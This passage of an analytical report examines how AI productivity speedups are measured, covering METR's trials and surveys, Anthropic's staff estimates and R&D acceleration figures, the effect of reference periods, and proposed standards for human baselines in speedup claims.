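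METR expected the speed figure to be higher, because people use AI for things they would never have done by hand. In its example, someone spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, 30 times as long. The other 36 hours of work would have taken the same time without AI, so the person appears to have done 156 hours of work in 40, a speedup of 3.9.

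But without AI, she would never have spent three weeks on that website. She would have spent the 4 hours on her ordinary work. If the website is worth as much to her employer as 10 hours of that work, the week's output is worth 46 ordinary hours instead of 40, a gain of 15%. If it is worth less than 4 hours of ordinary work, AI has made her week less valuable, even though it cut the time needed for the website by 116 hours. METR's staff call a job a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has made it quick.

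The gap between speed and value grows as AI gets better at one part of the job. In a more extreme version of METR's example, the engineer again divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes. A document still takes an hour, but a code change takes five hours by hand and one with AI. Without AI she finishes 4 documents and 0.8 of a code change, and with AI, 4 of each. METR supposes that the value of her day is the square root of documents times code changes, so that having plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of the other.

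| What the study compares | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the old day's work | 8 hours | 4.8 hours | 67% |
| Value of the day | √(4 × 0.8) = 1.79 | √(4 × 4) = 4 | 124% |
| Time for the new day's work | 24 hours | 8 hours | 200% |

A time study of the work she did before AI would show a gain of 67%, and a survey about the work she does now would show 200%. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) derives the order of the three gains from a general model of how people divide their time.

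Speed can also understate AI's value. If AI lets a biologist who can't program run an analysis that shows which experiment to do next, that may be worth far more than the few hours a programmer would have needed to write the code.

Value is harder to estimate than speed, and METR has several doubts about its respondents' answers. It designed two of the value questions to be roughly equivalent, but the answers differed noticeably. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents gave at least two value answers of ten times or more. METR could find public work by two of them and was confident both had exaggerated.

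Respondents also recalled that in March 2025, AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR notes that this matches what the developers in its first trial believed at about the same time. But those developers were wrong about the direction of the effect, so the agreement shows only that people's impressions are consistent.

### What Anthropic's staff report

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they used Claude in 59% of their work and believed it made them 50% more productive (Anthropic, 2025, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*). They also estimated that they would not have done 27% of the Claude-assisted work without it.

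That last figure lets us estimate how much the extra work matters. If both percentages refer to output, about 16% of the staff's output was work they would otherwise have skipped. Total output was 1.5 times what it would have been without Claude, and excluding the extra work lowers this to 1.26 times. The gain is then 26% if the extra work was worthless and 50% if it was as valuable as the rest.

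In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the staff also recalled that a year earlier they had used Claude in 28% of their work and that it had raised their productivity by only 20%. They chose their past use from five broad ranges, such as 20–40%. Anyone who remembers last year's tools as worse than they were will overstate the progress since then.

The system card that Anthropic published with Opus 4.6 in February 2026 reports larger gains. According to The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), staff estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. METR puts the number surveyed at fewer than 20. If there were 16 and only one answered 700%, excluding that answer would lower the mean to 115%.

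Anthropic also relied on a survey of 16 staff to argue in a risk report that Opus 4.6 could not automate its research. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticizes it on several grounds:

- The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.
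- The title and introduction told staff that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold, and a heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see".
- Five people first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, which METR thinks could have pressured them to lower their estimates.
- METR's 2025 trial gives reason to doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their work at all.

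Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that one person had never answered the question directly and that Anthropic had counted this as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

Most of these flaws would make the model look less capable, whereas the developers in the 2025 trial overestimated how much AI helped them. Staff at an AI company may have reason to exaggerate when asked how much faster the company's product makes them, and to play down its abilities when a high answer would lead to stricter safety rules.

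The largest staff estimate that Anthropic has published is a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, a later model, based on a Slack poll of about 130 people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic did not define "productivity". A fourfold gain could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which counts every Cadillac task in full. Or it could mean that AI helps as much as having everyone do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Redwood's author guessed that the gain was only about 1.55-fold by this stricter definition.

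The definition matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The Redwood post estimates that a fourfold gain in the strict sense would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to the threshold. By the same formula, a 1.55-fold gain would make it only about 1.2 times as fast. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

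### Old tools and familiar code

Defenders of these self-reports can reply that METR's 2025 trial is weak evidence about work today, because it tested early-2025 tools on code that the developers knew extremely well, and AI agents have improved a great deal since then. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task the developers knew best, which supports the point about familiar code. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) estimated that AI had saved him three hours on them. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed people up on new projects or unfamiliar code. The developer who had held back tasks wrote soon after the trial that anyone still citing its result in three months would be making a mistake.

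Anthropic adds that its staff have learned what to delegate. The conditions METR blamed for the slowdown, such as large codebases and unwritten project knowledge, are typical of the tasks Anthropic's staff say they keep for themselves. This is plausible, but METR's developers could also work by hand whenever they thought AI would not help. They chose badly, perhaps because they lacked practice, since only 44% had used Cursor before.

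The evidence that practice helps is weak. The one developer who seemed to have more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor was about 25% faster with AI. After the paper came out, another developer said he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks in the experienced group reduced the group's speedup to roughly zero.

The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor estimate of how AI affects developers' speed in late 2026. METR's second trial already pointed towards a speedup, and its estimates are probably too low. People may still badly misjudge how much AI helps them, even after months of using it.

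Correcting today's self-reports by the error METR measured in 2025 gives different speedups depending on how the error is applied. The median respondent in METR's 2026 survey reported a speedup of 3, which means that tasks took 33% of the unaided time. Developers in the 2025 trial believed their tasks took 80% of the unaided time, but they actually took 119%. If people still underestimate this share by 39 percentage points, the 33% becomes 72% and the speedup is 1.4. If they instead underestimate it by the same factor, 1.49, the speedup is 2.0. The 2025 data aren't enough to tell which correction is better, or whether people who now use agents every day make the same mistake. When METR published the survey, its 2025 trial was the only study it knew of that had both surveyed and timed the same people.

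## Comparing with an earlier period or an earlier model

Becker and colleagues found that developers increasingly refuse to work without AI. This makes an unaided baseline hard to observe, so evaluators often instead compare people using a new model with people using an older one, or a company's output this year with its output in an earlier year.

Both comparisons leave out what AI was already contributing at the reference point. Suppose a job takes 12 hours without AI, 6 hours with last year's model and 4 hours with this year's. The new model's speedup is 1.5 compared with the old model and 3 compared with no AI. To get the second figure from the first, the evaluator has to multiply by the old model's speedup over no AI. That speedup is 2 here, but in practice nobody may have measured it.

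Comparing a new model with an earlier one usually understates AI's total contribution, but it can also overstate it. If a job takes 12 hours without AI, 15 hours with last year's model and 4 hours with the new one, the new model's speedup is 3.75 compared with the old model but only 3 compared with no AI. METR's 2025 trial measured a slowdown, so comparisons with some older models may overstate AI's contribution in this way.

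### Fable 5 against Opus 4.6

In METR's pilot of 30 November 2026, people using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, a ratio of 1.8.

The pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much faster people reach the same result with Fable 5 than without it.

| Time needed without AI (assumed) | Speedup with Opus 4.6 | Speedup with Fable 5 |
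|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| 8 hours | 1 | 1.8 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 3.6 |
| 40 hours | 5 | 9.1 |

The pilot's result fits every row. The 1.8 is also the speedup over no AI only if Opus 4.6 made no difference at all.

The ratio may also depend on when the evaluator stops timing the older model. People who optimize a program often find the large gains early. If the Opus 4.6 group had made its last improvement after six hours, stopping the timing there instead of at eight hours would lower the ratio from 1.8 to 1.4. No ratio could be calculated for a result that only the Fable 5 group could reach.

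METR counted active human time, so the figure measures labor. It doesn't measure how much sooner the work was finished, because an agent can keep running while its user does something else. The figure also comes from one task with a clear numerical goal, which is the kind of work AI does best.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar test for models working alone. The company gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. The newer model's code was therefore about 17 times as fast as the older model's, but this compares the speed of the programs, not the time spent writing them.

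Anthropic adds that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster, so the reference point, the model in May 2025, still fell short of what a person could do in a working day. The company also warns that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves.

### Anthropic's pace of progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses an earlier period as its baseline. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

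The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's finding that scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

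| Analysis | Pace compared with the reference period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The range in the second row is wide because the benchmarks alone don't show how much harder one task is than another. Suppose a company's score rises by 10 points in the reference year and by 19 in the next. If each later point represents 60% as much progress as an earlier one, the 19 points equal 11.4 earlier points, and the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.1. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark scores are therefore compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

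The estimate also depends on which models the trend includes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces how it rose. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's estimate of the factor had been 1.5 or more in the document published with Opus 5.5, and it was about 1.7 in the one for a Haiku model. Adding recent unreleased models brought it to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Outsiders can't add the unreleased models to the trend. In August, for example, Anthropic had no plan to release an apparently stronger model that it called "Model 2", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

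#### A slow reference period

A company can appear to have accelerated because it was unusually slow before. Suppose it normally gains 10 points a year, but gains only 6 in a bad year and 12 the year after. Its pace has doubled compared with the bad year but risen by only 20% compared with a normal one. If some of the 12 points come from work delayed from the bad year, the delay inflates the ratio twice, because it lowers the earlier figure and raises the later one.

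METR found that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. This may partly explain why the ratio drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers. If the recent pace were the same in both analyses, the reference pace would have to be about 36% higher with the other developers included. But the ratio may also be lower because the other developers sped up less than Anthropic, in which case it would be weak evidence about Anthropic's earlier pace.

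Short summaries of the finding changed the reference period. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and Cotra describes the reference period as the previous twelve months. METR's reference period is 19 months. A twelve-month reference would probably give the slow stretch more weight and so produce a higher ratio.

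#### How much of it AI caused

Evaluators who compare with an earlier period credit AI with the effects of everything that changed in the meantime, unless they separate the causes. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models). In its view, much of the initial acceleration in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI, but by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase.

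That 80% is a subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If the estimate is right, AI's own effect is smaller than the headline ratio. If the pace in the reference period is 1, today's pace is 2. AI supplies 80% of the increase, so the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2).

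The reference period also included AI use. In August 2025, before that period ended, Anthropic's staff already believed that Claude made them 50% more productive. If AI accounted for a tenth of the pace in the reference period, today's pace without any AI would be 1.1, and AI's effect would be 1.8.

#### From pace to researcher uplift

Small differences in the ratio become large ones when forecasters use it to infer how much faster researchers have become. Cotra's estimate that AI multiplies researchers' labor about tenfold starts from a doubling of overall progress. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. AI speeds up only the methods, so they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.

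Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, labor has to grow by the square of the speedup in methods. Cotra uses a speedup of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, which means labor has to grow by a factor of 4 to 9. She raises that factor to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

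The table applies her steps, except for the final adjustment, to METR's other ratios. It assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration and that better methods account for between half and two thirds of progress, which matches her 2.5 to 3.

| Pace compared with the reference period | Implied researcher uplift |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 5.5 to 7.8 |
| 2.9 | 15 to 23 |

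All four ratios come from the same assessment. A forecast that starts from a tenfold uplift therefore depends heavily on METR's judgment that the true ratio is about 2. Much of the evidence for that judgment is redacted.

### Just below a factor of two

The ratio also matters for the doubling threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

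Anthropic could defend the wording "less than two" because its estimate was below 2 and it thought that estimate was probably too high. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR has the better case, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. If the reference pace had been 1.5% slower, the same indicator would have given 2. If the indicator was about as uncertain as METR's benchmark estimate and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that the true factor exceeded 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which lowers that chance, but readers of the public report would hardly have guessed that a factor above 2 was worth considering.

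METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in its early November filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress. Cotra thinks the company had already crossed it.

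The August statement and the policy also use different baselines for the doubling. Benzinga reports that the statement compares the speed of the work with how fast it would go without AI. The policy, as Cotra describes it, compares overall progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and requires that AI can plausibly explain the difference. In the example above, where AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress is twice as fast as before but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, so a company could meet the policy's test but not the statement's.

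Using the fastest sustained rate keeps a slow reference period from inflating the speedup. If that rate was 20% higher than the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, METR's 1.9 becomes 1.6. But if AI was already adding 10% to the pace in those months, removing its contribution from the baseline raises 1.9 to 2.1. Anyone applying the policy has to make both adjustments, and the second is difficult because it requires estimating how much AI contributed in the past.

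### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's best-known figure compares the code its engineers merged in the second quarter of 2026 with what they merged in earlier years. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another, while Kwa uses 2021–2024. The 2024 and 2021–2024 baselines give the same ratio because output per engineer was flat through 2024. Including 2025 would lower the ratio a little, to about 7 if output that year averaged 1.75 times the earlier level.

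Using a recent reference period makes far more difference. Kwa also gives output per person for two later quarters, so the spring 2026 figure produces three ratios, one for each reference period.

| Reference period | Code per person, compared with 2021–2024 | Second quarter of 2026 compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2024 | 1 | 8 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

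The years 2021–2024 are close to a baseline without AI, because Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the merged code until Claude Code appeared in February 2025. But the company's staff and software also changed after 2024, and this comparison can't separate the effect of those changes from the effect of AI.

The figure is an average per contributor, which a few people can raise. If nine engineers triple their output and the tenth produces 53 times as much as before, the average increase is eightfold. Anthropic calls eightfold "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

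#### Kwa's argument

Kwa accepts that eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research, but argues that it still implies an uplift above 2 for each researcher. In his simplest model, research output is

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of code grows by a factor of M and the amount of other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of M^β. With M at 8 and β at one half, output grows by a factor of about 2.8.

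The conclusion has some room for error. If β is one half, a fourfold increase in useful code is enough for an uplift of 2. If useful code really did grow eightfold, the uplift is above 2 as long as researchers used to spend more than a third of their time coding.

The uplift stays close to 2.8 in a more general model, which Kwa uses to answer the objection that extra code is nearly worthless when the rest of the work can't keep up. In this model, code and other work can replace each other to varying degrees. If they replace each other poorly, researchers with a fast coding assistant should move their time to other work. Producing eight times the code would then require AI to make coding about 23 times as fast, and the freed time would give an uplift of 2.75. If the two replace each other easily, researchers should code almost all day. AI then needs to make coding only 4.2 times as fast, and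 the uplift is 3.07.

In the extreme case, every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Researchers who used to split their time evenly between coding and other work could then at most double their code output, even if AI wrote the code instantly. An eightfold increase would be impossible, and Kwa concludes that the bottleneck can't be that severe.

This reasoning assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. If they write more code because it has become easy and enjoyable, their code output could rise eightfold even though other work is the bottleneck. Kwa accepts that this is plausible. The developers in METR's 2025 trial kept using AI while it slowed them down, so people do not always notice when a tool is a poor use of their time.

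#### Wordy code and code of little value

Treating the eightfold increase in code as an eightfold speedup also assumes that the amount of useful code grew eightfold. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers' changes contained roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they worked with AI as when they worked without it (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code became wordier by the same factor, the eightfold increase falls to a factor of 4.4. Kwa then uses a version of his model in which AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code, and gets an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

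Kwa doubts that wordiness can explain more than a factor of about two. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and he has the impression that the newer models are not much wordier. The later rise from 2.5 to 8 must therefore come mostly from something else.

The extra code could be code that nobody needs much. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a program that diagrams how all the tasks in a project depend on each other. Nate Rush, a colleague, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that perhaps half of it has very little value. This would leave about 2.5 times as much real code, for which the simple model gives an uplift of only 1.6. Rush finds a doubling plausible but objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from a single measure.

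Anthropic could settle part of this disagreement by taking samples of code from 2024 and 2026, having a model delete every line the programs don't need, and comparing how much remains. That would measure wordiness, but someone would still have to judge whether the programs were worth writing.

Work other than coding could change the estimate in either direction. If AI makes researchers 1.3 times as productive at that work, the simple model's uplift rises from 2.8 to 3.2. But Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. If the extra reviewing reduced researchers' other output by 20%, the uplift would instead fall to 2.5. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 is reasonable, but given Rush's objection, a figure below 2 is also possible.

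Anthropic's staff reported a higher figure, the fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, when the company asked them to compare working with AI to working without it on projects they would have done anyway. Kwa takes this as a sign that AI helps with more than code, but he discounts the figure because it is self-reported.

### Reference years in forecasts

Forecasters face the same choice of reference when they estimate how much AI will speed up progress. In a survey, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, asked respondents to compare progress with a world that had no AI from after 2022. A panel beside the published scenario used a world with no AI from after 2023. In its timeline models, the group used a reference that also included AI from 2024.

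The panel's label referred to the speedups that "AI provides" without giving a reference year. One person who discussed the survey with the group had assumed the figures compared AI with no AI, and expected most readers to assume the same. The group agreed to use 2023 in the survey too, but doubted that many people were seriously confused. The group had avoided "no AI" as the reference because people find it easier to compare with something recent than to remember working without AI.

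Suppose a future AI makes progress 2.4 times as fast as it would be with no AI. The table shows the speedup a forecaster should give for different reference points, using invented values for the older AI's contribution.

| Reference | Pace compared with no AI | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 2.4 |
| AI of 2022 | 1 | 2.4 |
| AI of 2023 | 1.05 | 2.3 |
| AI of 2024 | 1.2 | 2 |
| AI of 2025 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

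Moving the reference year from 2022 to 2023 changes the estimated speedup little, because AI was not much use for research in either year. Moving it to 2025 lowers the estimate by a third, to 1.6. A reader who takes the 1.6 as a comparison with no AI would seriously underestimate how much AI contributes.

Comparing each year's AI with the previous year's can hide almost all of the growth in speedup. If progress with each year's AI is 1.5 times as fast as it would be with the previous year's, a survey that always asks about last year's model will get the answer 1.5 each year, even though after four years progress will be about five times as fast as it would be with the first year's AI.

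## Standards for building and reporting a human baseline

Readers can often correct for a human baseline that is too slow or too fast if they know whom the evaluators timed and how, but few evaluators publish enough detail. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) used a checklist to review 115 human baselines from evaluations of large AI models. They concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure how AI and people differ.

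*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the papers behind 101 tests in which an AI answers questions about images. Of these papers, 51.5% had no human baseline, and another 27.7% gave a human score without stating how many people it was based on. Only one paper stated a time limit.

Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter, using 960 questions from ten of these tests. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 67% right. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81%. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first group and 6 beat the second. On one test, V*, the published human score is 99%, but people with unlimited time scored only 61%. V* depends on small details in large images, and those details may have been too small to see on the participants' screens.

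### From design to reporting

An evaluator makes choices about a human baseline at five stages: design, recruitment, execution, analysis and reporting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) draws on Wei and colleagues at each stage. STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether an AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It applies to test scores rather than speedups, but human baselines for both can have the same flaws.

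At the design stage, the evaluator decides how many people to test, ideally with a power calculation, which gives the sample size needed to detect a difference of a given size. If people's times vary as much as those of METR's baseliners, for whom one standard deviation is a factor of 2.3, six completed attempts are enough to estimate the typical time for a task to within a factor of 2, with 95% confidence. Estimating it to within a factor of 1.25 takes 54 attempts. Shortening the test for people to save money makes the human and AI results harder to compare.

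Recruitment can bias a baseline if, for example, all the experts come from one research group. The word "expert" can also cover people with very different specialties. McCaslin and colleagues invent a model report in which 15 experts average 62% on a biology test, while the microbiologists among them average 71% on questions about modifying pathogens. An AI that scored 65% on those questions would be above the experts' overall average but below the microbiologists' average.

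Participants in a human baseline need enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try hard. AI developers work hard to get the best performance out of a model, and McCaslin and colleagues argue that evaluators should do the same for people. Otherwise the human score is too low, and the model looks stronger and more dangerous than it is. On timed tasks, weak motivation can bias the result in either direction, because people may dawdle or give up.

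When analyzing results, evaluators should use comparable statistics for people and AI and give the uncertainty of both. STREAM sets out what they should report, with half credit for the minimum and full credit for more detail.

| Subject | Needed for half credit | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How the evaluator recruited them |
| Results | Human scores | Their uncertainty, the reason for the choice of statistic, and any important differences between the human and AI tests |
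| Conditions | Time allowed and resources, such as internet access | How the evaluator motivated people, and how long they actually spent |
| If there is no human baseline | The reason, and another point of comparison | Details such as the estimated cost, and the main uncertainties of the other comparison |

All of this must be in the document that reports the AI's result, so a developer gets no credit for details in an older paper. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a badly flawed evaluation can satisfy it, as long as readers can see the flaws.

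### How closely evaluators follow the rules

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports that AI companies had published before the STREAM standard existed against that standard. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion fully or partly. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores. Reed and colleagues added them from other publications and found that the model beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest.

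Even in this comparison, the experts had to select every correct answer to a question on the virology test, while Gemini had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on an early form of the easier, single-answer version and 44% on the version the experts took.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, follows these standards well in one place and less well in another. It follows them better for a task in which people or models predict how well RNA sequences work and design new ones. Anthropic reports that 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology had attempted the task since 2018. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours, and the same rubric applied to people and models. Anthropic compares the model with both the 75th percentile of participants and the best participant. It also warns that results from another version of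 the task, in which models could read earlier attempts, aren't comparable with the human results. But the description omits which tools participants could use, and those changed a great deal after 2018.

For a virology test, the card gives the experts' average score of 0.221 and refers readers to earlier cards for details, which earns no credit under STREAM. Anthropic has stopped running many of its automated tests of AI research ability because recent models passed the highest human baselines. To judge whether AI can automate its research, the company now relies more on its pace of progress and on how well the model does in daily work, where the human comparison is much less precise.

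An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, argues that the RNA comparison was unfair to the model. Each attempt was allowed a million tokens, which would cost $50 at the price of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Two to three hours of a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much, though the review's overall estimate is that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. The model should have had a larger budget if the aim is to find out what $500 can buy, but the two sides were about equal for a test of what can be done in an afternoon.

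Some benchmark developers now describe precisely how they measure human time. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a set of long office tasks, defines it as the time a junior worker needs without AI. Its developers interviewed 20 annotators, tested their basic skills and gave each task to at least two of them. When two times differed a lot, a third person did the task, and the human time is the average of the two shortest valid times. This rule shortens the human time. If three people take 2, 5 and 6 hours, it gives 3.5 hours instead of their average of 4.3. Readers can allow for this because the rule is public.

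*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) has no controlled human baseline for its 110 tasks, but it estimates the cost of one. Editing records from the people who prepared the model answers suggest that each task takes about three hours. At $15 an hour, one attempt at every task would cost about $4,950. Many benchmarks report no human times. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents for long tasks, found only a small set that report them directly and called for more benchmarks to do so.

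### A standard for speedup claims

STREAM does not cover some of the information a speedup claim needs, such as how long people spent checking the AI's work. The table lists seven proposed rules. Some come from published guidance, while others are based only on measurements of how much a speedup can change when evaluators ignore them.

| Rule | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Name the reference population | Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same repairs | Published guidance: McCaslin and colleagues |
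| Report measured and assumed times separately | Assumed times for easy programming issues were too short by a factor of 8, while AI judges mostly guess too long | Evidence only |
| Publish failed attempts and the averaging rule | Counting failures raises METR's time horizons by 28 to 47%, as ErnestScribbler found | Guidance for the choice of statistic; evidence for the failures |
| Hold people and AI to one specification and one quality standard | Maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass automatic tests | Published guidance: Kang and colleagues |
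| Count review and repair | GPT-5's speedup on OpenAI's GDPval tasks falls from 90 to 1.12 | Evidence only |
| State the counterfactual and its date | Anthropic's code output per person in spring 2026 was 8 times that of 2021–2024 but 1.4 times that of the quarter before | Evidence only |
| Give the result under at least two defensible baselines | GPT-5.4's time horizon on Project Euler is 4.3 or 7.2 hours, depending on whether the 5 or the 10 fastest solvers set the human time | Evidence only |

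The evaluator should state the baseline participants' occupations, how much experience they have and whether they already knew the project, because a claim like "faster than engineers" does not specify the reference population.

Separating measured from assumed times means reporting the number of tasks and the speedup for each group. Suppose the speedup is 3 on 40 timed tasks and 15 on 10 tasks with guessed times. The average of 5.4 would hide that most of the apparent gain comes from the tasks with guessed times. The AI may help more on the second group, but readers should know that nobody has checked.

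The best way to report failed attempts is to release the time and outcome of every attempt. Readers who prefer a different average can then calculate it. The data should also include an anonymous code for each person, so that others can check whether the stronger people took the harder tasks.

When evaluators can't avoid giving people and AI slightly different tasks, for instance because people need a different interface, the next best option is to disclose the difference, as in STREAM.

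METR's November 2026 pilot set a good example of specifying the counterfactual by naming both the newer model and the older one. A baseline described only as "before AI" could mean 2021 or last spring.

A defensible baseline is an alternative that someone might really choose, such as hiring a contractor or asking the maintainer. Kang and colleagues recommend unlimited viewing time for the standard human baseline and reserve 80-millisecond glimpses for studying errors, so the 13 models that beat the group with 80 milliseconds are poor evidence of superhuman vision. The evaluator should pick both baselines before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could easily add a second one that happens to agree with the first. McCaslin and colleagues also recommend setting in advance the scores at which a developer would call a model dangerous.

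### "20 times faster", rewritten

Suppose a company announces that its coding agent fixes bugs 20 times faster than engineers. The agent ran for 12 minutes on average, and a manager had guessed that an engineer would need 4 hours.

To meet the standard, the company picks ten bugs at random from its billing software. It runs the agent four times on each, and it times three outside contractors and one maintainer on each bug. It could then publish this:

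> In October 2026 we measured how long it takes to get a bug in our billing software fixed and accepted. Using our agent was 2.2 times as fast as having an outside contractor do the work without AI (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 2.8), and 1.2 times as fast as having a maintainer do it without AI. We measured all human times. The contractors had at least three years' experience but had never seen the code. They averaged 3 hours over 24 successful attempts. Six other attempts failed after an average of 4 hours, and counting those hours raises the speedup over contractors to 2.4. The maintainers fixed all ten bugs and averaged 50 minutes. Everyone's work went through the same review, and the agent's fixes passed in 28 of 40 runs. Our figures include the agent's 12 minutes, 15 minutes of review and small repairs, and the time to redo the failures by hand.

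The figures follow from the formula for delegated work. Against contractors, the expected time with the agent is 12 + 15 + 0.3 × 180 = 81 minutes, so the speedup is 180 / 81 = 2.2. Against maintainers, the expected time is 12 + 15 + 0.3 × 50 = 42 minutes, so the speedup is 50 / 42 = 1.2. This assumes that the bugs the agent fails on take people no longer to fix than the others. If they do take longer, the company should add up the times bug by bug, and the speedups will be lower.

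Most of the fall from 20 to 2.4 comes from including review and failed runs, not from the manager's guess. The guess matches the contractors' time once their failed attempts are counted, because 24 successes at 3 hours and 6 failures at 4 hours make 96 hours, or 4 hours per success. For the maintainers, though, the guess also mattered, because it was almost five times too long.

The full statement is too long for a headline, but a shorter version can still be accurate: "Twice as fast as outside contractors and slightly faster than our own engineers, including review."

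### Cost, scarce experts and very long tasks

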